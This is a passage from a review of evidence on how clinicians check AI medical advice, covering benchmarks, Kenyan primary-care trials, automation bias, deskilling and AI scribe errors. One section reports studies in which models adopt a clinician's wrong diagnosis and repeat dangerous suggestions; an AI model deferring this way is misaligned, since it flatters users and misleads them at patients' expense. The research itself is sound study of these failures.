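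The benchmark covers general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and specialist medical models, such as Google's MedGemma family. The four search-based clinical tools come from AMBOSS, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. AMBOSS (*Independent benchmark*, 2026) and Doximity each announced that their own tool came first, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four, so the benchmark is not a good basis for a hospital to choose between them.

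The benchmark's first version, which tested older systems, shows how far apart models can be. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* lists these rates:

| System | Severe errors per 100 cases, first version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| AMBOSS LiSA 1.0 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| o4-mini | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.1 |

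The revised version's range of 2.9% to 24.6% is the share of cases with a severe error, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. In that version, every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, though the search-based tools' performance dropped less.

Most of the severe errors are omissions, partly because the benchmark treats each answer as a complete consultation. The grader often marks an action as missing if the advice only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling or follow-up that a physician might arrange without prompting. Doing nothing scores worse than any of the systems because these patients needed something done. The rates therefore describe what could happen if a clinician followed the advice and added nothing to it, and don't predict how often patients come to harm.

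### The good advice that physicians left out

Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians to see what clinicians add. Each physician wrote plans for two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans gained points for including the right actions and lost points for including wrong ones, with a severe error weighing 24 times as much as a mild one.

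Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many of the models alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians exchanged any messages with GPT-5.4, and those who did averaged fewer than two exchanges per case. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans. Physicians who used AI did much better than those who didn't, but they had chosen to use it, so they may have differed in skill or had easier cases.

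Wu and colleagues then compared what GPT-5.4 had told the physicians with the plans they wrote. The physicians had left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 made in the chat. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, including the bad ones, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4.

This complicates Emanuel and colleagues' claim that physicians make a good model worse. The physicians here knew useful things that GPT-5.4 had left out, but they lost that advantage by dropping much of what it got right. Copying in every suggestion wouldn't necessarily be good practice, though, because the raters considered only medical harm to the patient and didn't mark plans down for being expensive or time-consuming. A physician may be right to leave out a marginal blood test, but expense and time are weak reasons to omit something three specialists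 consider vital.

A second model can find some omissions before a physician sees the advice. In the same study, review by a model from another company outperformed self-review by 2.6 points. The final reviewer had to be a strong model, since a badly chosen team of models could do worse than one model alone.

### A model that checks clinicians' work

The largest tests in live care come from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Clinicians usually review a model's output, but Penda's tool, AI Consult, reviews theirs. As the officer fills in the record, GPT-4o reads it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal means a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before going on, though she still decides what to do.

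Officers had to click a button to use an earlier version of Penda's tool. They did so in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the checks automatic, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where about half the clinicians used it. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. This equals one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

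The clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits that began with a red output fell from 45% to 35% over the study. The benefit grew after Penda started actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so switching it on was probably not enough to get the full benefit.

Korom and colleagues are mostly employees of Penda or OpenAI, and their reviewers judged care from the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. The later randomised trial gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

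### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning each officer was randomly assigned to a group along with all their patients. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

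Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes these ratings in its headline as improved decisions. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better plan in the notes may not mean the patient received different care.

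Agweyu and colleagues also checked several specific decisions. An odds ratio below 1 in this table means that something happened less often with the tool, after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers.

| Decision | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
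| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 24% | 20% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five assessed for it | 36% | 38% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Patient classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

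Only the last row shows a clear difference, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. Several of the groups were small (only 59 patients received a malaria drug), so the table doesn't rule out real improvements. Still, the lack of clear differences in the other rows makes the better notes weaker evidence of better decisions. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

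Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

Officers followed only 195 of the 1,000 alerts in full, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have set aside some or all of the advice. This is the same kind of loss that *f* measures in the error formula. Officers may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test, but such reasons probably don't explain most of these decisions.

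### Why the odds ratio favours the tool

The trial mainly tested whether patients did better. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which of them had been seen with the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Two family physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

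Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). From these raw counts, the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it. The adjusted odds ratio is 0.77, which favours the tool.

The likeliest reason for the reversal is that the two groups attended different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool but only 8.6% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse whatever the tool does. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

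| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics together | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis makes a fairer comparison by allowing for differences between clinics and between officers. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 real clinics.

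The adjusted ratio of 0.77 is too uncertain to establish that the tool helped patients. Its interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both a substantial benefit and a slight harm. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw rates give no good reason to think the tool harmed patients.

### What happened to patients

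Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Their result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Penda already audits its officers and gives them feedback, so the tool may have had less to correct than it would elsewhere. Fourteen days is also too short to show most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes.

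Hospital admissions and deaths would be more persuasive than a panel's judgment of treatment failure, but they are rare in primary care. They affected 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers linked none of the serious events to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

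The earlier Penda study had similar results. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both studies, done at the same clinics, found better ratings of the written record, but neither established that patients recovered better.

Pooling smaller studies hasn't settled whether working with a model makes clinicians more accurate. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria, but only two could be combined on accuracy. In those two, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a large drop and a large gain in accuracy.

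Two other results, for combined scores on diagnosis and management, showed a gain of 4.88 points, with an interval of 0.65 to 9.12. But another hospital may not see a similar gain, because the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, runs from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of about 41. Wang and colleagues also found no overall time savings.

The scoping review by Strong and colleagues is far broader, though it includes AI of every kind. Of its 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported a positive result. That share is a poor guide to how often AI helps, because each study used its own measure of success, such as speed or whether staff liked the tool. Fifty-four of the studies didn't compare people working with AI against people working without it. Even among the 26 studies about treatment, only four measured success by patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks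 or deaths from sepsis.

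## Why reviewers miss errors or reject good advice

Clinicians in the Kenyan trial and in NOHARM left out much of the good advice they received. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of accepting bad advice. In the error formula, automation bias lowers *d*, the share of a model's errors that the reviewer corrects, and under-reliance raises *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer turns into errors. Reducing one problem can worsen the other, because a physician who learns to distrust a model will probably catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its good advice.

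A review has four steps, and each can go wrong. The table uses the example of Mrs Doyle's physician considering the tool's advice to double the furosemide to 160 mg a day.

| Step | What can go wrong | Mrs Doyle's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view of the case | The physician skips this and has nothing to compare the advice with, or types her view in and gets it back | She tells the tool that the heart failure is getting worse |
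| Read the advice | Fluent reasoning hides a false starting point | Doubling the dose makes sense if the patient takes 80 mg |
| Decide how closely to check | She checks whatever is quick to check | She looks up the maximum dose but doesn't ring Anne about the tablets |
| Accept, edit or reject | She accepts wrong advice or discards right advice | She approves 160 mg, or refuses any increase for a patient who needs more than she is getting |

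### What the clinician types can shape the answer

A physician who wants a second opinion will often tell the model what she suspects. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected models' answers on 61 published hospital cases. They ran eight models at various settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version answered first from the facts of the case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and being told to do its own analysis. Some lists came from expert reasoning and included the right diagnosis. Others left it out and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might take, some of them dangerous.

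When given an expert's list, the model versions named the right diagnosis among their possibilities 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain is probably copying, since the expert's list included the diagnosis. When given a misleading list, they named it 5.4 points less often on average, ranging from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no loss for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

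The model also sometimes repeated the clinician's dangerous suggestions in its own plan. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times. On average, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps reappeared in at least one run, and 5.3% reappeared in more than half. To a physician reading such a plan, her own mistake would appear to have independent support.

A second opinion is useful because the second person may make different mistakes. Lopez and colleagues tested how informative a model's agreement is by having a simulated clinician argue for a different diagnosis after the model had settled on one. The clinician's diagnosis was sometimes right and sometimes plausible but wrong. The last column of this table is the first percentage divided by the second.

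| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, standard | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, no added reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with added reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% | about 4 |
| Qwen3 80B, with added reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |

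A ratio of 1 means that the model's switch to the physician's view is no evidence that she is right. Suppose she and the model disagree, and she thinks each is equally likely to be right. If GPT-4o then switches to her view, her chance of being right is still about 50%. If GPT-5 with added reasoning switches, her chance rises to about 80%. But that version kept its wrong diagnosis in nearly three-quarters of the cases where the clinician was right, so its failure to switch does not prove that she is wrong. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital would have to test the one it uses.

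Lopez and colleagues tested a remedy that takes seconds. They told three of the models that the clinician was inexperienced, unsure of her reasoning, or both. These prompts recovered most or all of the lost diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert input. Mildly harmful steps that reappeared in more than half the runs fell from 23.2% to 2.8%. But the prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. A physician who is confidently wrong also has no reason to add the warning, so the software would have to add it for her.

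### Accepting advice that is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how physicians respond to bad advice. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half the physicians had error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

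Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group listed the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group.

Both groups had sound advice on three of the cases, so most of the gap presumably comes from the other three. If all of it does, physicians lost about 23 points on each flawed case, twice the unadjusted difference. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice.

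The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm of following bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other physicians had. The trial also had no untrained group, so although 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice, it may still have helped. Errors in half the cases is a far higher rate than any system had in NOHARM. Rarer errors would do less damage overall, but a physician who has seen fifty sound answers in a row may check the next one less carefully.

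Some apparent automation bias is coincidence, because the same cases are difficult for both physicians and models. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

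Only the 17-point difference could be automation bias, and it may be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19). Across all the consultations, the display raised the share with the right diagnosis in the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Evidence from live care is more limited but more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers tried to classify physicians' notes by whether PreA had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's content. But the result would have been the same if physicians had ignored PreA, and it doesn't show how they respond when the content is wrong.

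### Deciding how closely to check

Physicians can't verify every statement in every output, so they have to choose which ones to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and generative AI, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. But the statements that are hard to verify are often the important ones, as with Mrs Doyle's dose. The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. It also reports that showing the system's reasons doesn't consistently help, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

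Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. The trainees most often checked answers against guidelines or other established references. Many said they also relied on knowing enough about the subject to notice when something was wrong. Seven thought general practitioners were especially likely to accept answers uncritically, because their field is so broad and they often have no colleague to ask. Three admitted that a model's answer had strongly influenced them, or nearly had.

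Extra checking can also reinforce a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave non-specialists long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A likely cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues used questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong but not overall. None of this work concerned clinical practice. A cardiologist reading about furosemide knows far more about the subject than these participants knew about their questions, but a generalist reading advice from an unfamiliar specialty is closer to their position.

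### Rejecting advice that is right

A physician who has caught a model inventing a reference has good reason to doubt its next answer, but it is hard to know how much to doubt it. Most of the trainees Dreher and colleagues interviewed had seen invented references or other false content. One trainee described using a model for ideas: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This rule is sensible if the physician investigates when the model disagrees with her, but if she simply returns to her first opinion, she loses advice that could have corrected her.

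Experts may be more prone to overriding a model's advice and returning to their own opinions, since they hold stronger opinions and have more experience of being right. Emanuel and colleagues worry about this, but poor results with a model don't prove that it happened. Poor prompting could also explain the results in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists, the physicians who perform colonoscopies. The AI they used analyses live video of the bowel and is not a language model. It marks possible polyps, growths that can become cancerous, and the physician decides whether to examine or remove them. With the software, the less experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. The experienced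 ones found one in 26.7%, compared with 28.3% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experts may have dismissed correct prompts, or they may already have been finding most of what the software marked. The Norwegian figures cannot separate these explanations. A much larger American study suggests that experts can benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that in more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, endoscopists with the software found more precancerous growths at every skill level.

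### Whether reviewers keep the skill to check

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill when they work with AI also comes from colonoscopy. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced the software in late 2021. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the centres' endoscopists had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the centres had the software, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it used AI (American College of Gastroenterology, 2025). The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

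Before the software arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations without AI. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before. Perhaps skills had declined so much that the software made up only part of the loss. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or heavier workloads left less time for each examination. A before-and-after comparison can't rule these out.

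Pedersen and colleagues, who include Mori, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations in the first period and 27.2% in the last, an odds ratio of 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.73, so the Norwegian result makes a loss that large unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. The comparison is rough because the Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size.

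The result for the less experienced Norwegians, 31.9% in the first period and 36.3% in the last, is harder to interpret. They were still learning, and more than a year passed between the two periods, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Polish finding as a signal from a single study with a weak design, and that description still seems fair after the Norwegian trial.

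Spotting a growth on a moving image and working out why a patient is dizzy are different skills, and neither study shows how years of work with a language model affect clinical reasoning. Lenharo describes a closer parallel from outside medicine, a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is what a reviewer has to do. They had failed to learn something new, which is the danger for trainees, but this differs from an experienced physician forgetting what she once knew.

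Losing a skill isn't always a problem, but physicians who review an AI's diagnoses need diagnostic skill to judge them. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many complications without opening it. Medicine may adapt to language models in the same way, but the comparison doesn't hold for reviewers, because surgeons can judge whether the new operation is going well without being able to do the old one. Clinicians seem aware of the risk. In a US survey that Lenharo cites, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

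### Remedies, and the time they take

#### Own judgment first

Nine of the 17 trainees in Germany described using AI to check an assessment they had already made. Making an assessment first gives a reviewer something to compare the advice with, but Everett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy over seeing the model's opinion first. Their trial could not show whether writing down a view first helps physicians maintain their reasoning skills over several years.

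Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer before typing in any opinion, at least with models that tend to agree with the user. A physician can still note her own view privately. If each note took 30 seconds, this would add 10 minutes to a day with 20 difficult cases, which seems reasonable. Doing the same for 40 routine message drafts would take 20 minutes and could use up much of the time the drafts save.

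#### Confidence signals

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to direct physicians' attention to the advice most likely to be wrong. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a confidence rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

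According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average set the colour of the light. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant one above that but below 100%, and green meant exactly 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 60% would average about 77% and produce a red light. A single rating of 99% would prevent a green light, so much sound advice would presumably appear orange.

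Only two of the three raters were independent, because GPT-5.1 was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers inserted the errors into that advice, and a model may detect inserted errors more easily than mistakes it would make itself. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the colours together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

Both groups had a session of about 75 minutes, so the improvement doesn't seem to have required a longer one. Reading a colour takes almost no time, but a physician in a clinic who investigates every red light will have to find extra minutes. The colours also wouldn't have helped with Mrs Doyle's dose if all three raters had read the same incorrect chart.

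#### A second model as checker

A health service can have another model criticise the advice before the physician reads it, as in NOHARM, instead of showing her a rating. Lopez and colleagues tested a simpler filter, which runs one model 20 times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. It reduced the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. Losing helpful steps is a serious drawback when most severe errors are omissions.

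The extra runs use computing time and may delay the answer. The clinician must also review false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a checker flags 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. The clinician receives 118 flags, 21 for real errors and 97 for false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes nearly four hours, compared with 33 hours to review all 1,000 outputs with the same care. However, the checker misses nine errors, and the clinician may now be less likely to look for them. A service would need to measure its own checker's rates before relying on it.

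#### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish study, endoscopists had AI on some days and not on others, and they did nearly half their examinations without it in the three months after it was introduced. Their unassisted detection rate was still lower than before. "There is no established solution against deskilling right now," Mori told Lenharo.

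Some patients would also lose the benefit of AI on a day set aside for practising without it. The less experienced endoscopists in Norway found polyps of at least 5 mm in about eight more examinations per 100 with AI than without it. Practising on written cases avoids this problem. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked in a web application with a built-in chatbot. A clinic could do something similar with old cases and planted errors. Qazi and colleagues allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, so two cases a month would take each physician around 25 minutes.

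## Checking notes and messages that a model has drafted

A physician can judge treatment advice partly from her medical knowledge. That knowledge helps less with a draft visit note, because most of the note concerns what the patient said and what happened during the visit. She has to check the note against her memory or, if the clinic keeps one, a recording.

### From recording to record

An ambient scribe records and transcribes the consultation. A model then picks out what seems clinically relevant and arranges it under headings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that this step takes judgement about what the record can safely leave out. The physician edits and signs the draft, and other people and software then treat it as fact.

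Mistakes can enter before the model writes anything. The microphone doesn't pick up some of what belongs in a note, such as how stiff a joint felt. Interpreters also make errors, and AI scribes often pass them on. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that two scribes in simulated visits carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into the note. Of the ten errors in translating the patient's words, one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten.

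Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. One scribe replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, with cetirizine, an antihistamine, probably because the names sound alike. The other two recorded a thumb splint as applied, although the clinician had changed it to a wrist brace immediately afterwards.

An error in a signed note can spread to other records. Mrs Doyle's note lists her furosemide as twice a day, when Anne gives it once. If the physician refers her to a cardiologist and a model drafts the letter from the note, the cardiologist may copy the dose into her own record. Six months later, another model summarising the chart could find the same dose in three documents. All three depend on one wrong sentence, even though they seem to confirm one another, and nobody wrote down Anne's remark. Copying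 like this predates language models. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study of hospital records in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated.

### Inventions and omissions

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the notes it drafted for them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of the notes left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented content, and 9.3% misused something that someone had actually said.

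The physicians found more omissions (64) than inventions (41), but they rated 9 of the inventions as a serious risk if nobody corrected them, compared with 7 of the omissions. Overall, 5.3% of the notes had an error that serious. The true rate may be higher, because the physicians typically rated the notes about four hours after the visit and could count an omission only if they remembered the missing fact.

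Fox and colleagues used models to search each of 565 notes twelve times and found 13,678 possible errors in total. They then used two models from different companies to try to refute the more important ones. The 618 that survived were in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team, who did not know which findings had survived, upheld 20 of a sample of 21. Some of the errors were invented names, sexes or dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. Excluding those, 24.8% of the notes had an error.

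| Study | What the percentages are shares of | Invented content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes | 11.5% | 18% |
| Fox and colleagues | Verified errors | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| Asgari and colleagues (2025), vendor-affiliated | Sentences in the note (inventions) or the transcript (omissions) | 1.47% | 3.45% |

The rates in the last row look low because they are per sentence. If a note has 25 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, independently of the others, about 31% of notes will contain at least one.

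The strictness of the reviewer affects the error rate even more. Fox and colleagues had a model judge the same possible errors in 115 of their notes by a more lenient test, whether a reasonable reviewer would want them corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their original review, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Their strict test probably explains part of this gap, because it made omissions hard to prove. A hospital therefore can't compare two vendors' error rates unless it knows how each vendor counted errors.

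Fox and colleagues cite a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers in which blinded raters preferred the human notes on every measure of quality. The other evidence above does not show that scribes write worse notes than people do, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes missing data as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation.

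As with treatment advice, omissions are the harder errors to catch. To find one in a note, a clinician has to reconstruct the visit from memory. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that this brings back some of the work the scribe was supposed to remove. AHRQ also warns that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall fewer details than if they had written the notes themselves.

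### Replies to patients

When Anne writes to the clinic that her mother is dizzy, software passes the message, sometimes with recent chart entries, to a model that drafts a reply. The nurse can send the draft, edit it or write her own. Anne may act on the reply within minutes, so a later reader is less likely to catch a mistake in time than with a note. The reply also stays in the chart. If it tells Mrs Doyle to drink more water, a later summary may list extra fluids as part of her care, and the next nurse may repeat the advice.

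Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians notice errors in model-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 simulated messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists three of them: a misspelt medicine, outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice and a missed warning of a possible blood clot. The fourth draft gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five physicians caught the error.

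In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted responses containing four errors. On average they missed two-thirds of the errors, so *d* in the error formula was about a third. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient depended on the answers.

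Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that somebody checked the facts, even though hospitals can easily track them. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. Hospitals could use such figures to spot a physician who has stopped reading the drafts, but not to tell whether the others are checking for factual errors.

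In practice, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so it also gave staff unneeded text to read. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts save about 20 seconds per reply, which implies that a reply normally takes just under five minutes.

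Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which adapting drafts to each physician's writing style improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%.

### Records in social work

Social workers assess people's needs and arrange their care, usually without a clinical licence. Many now sign records that a model has drafted. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 UK councils use Magic Notes, one of the tools that draft these records. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, interviewed 39 people, most of them social workers, about these tools.

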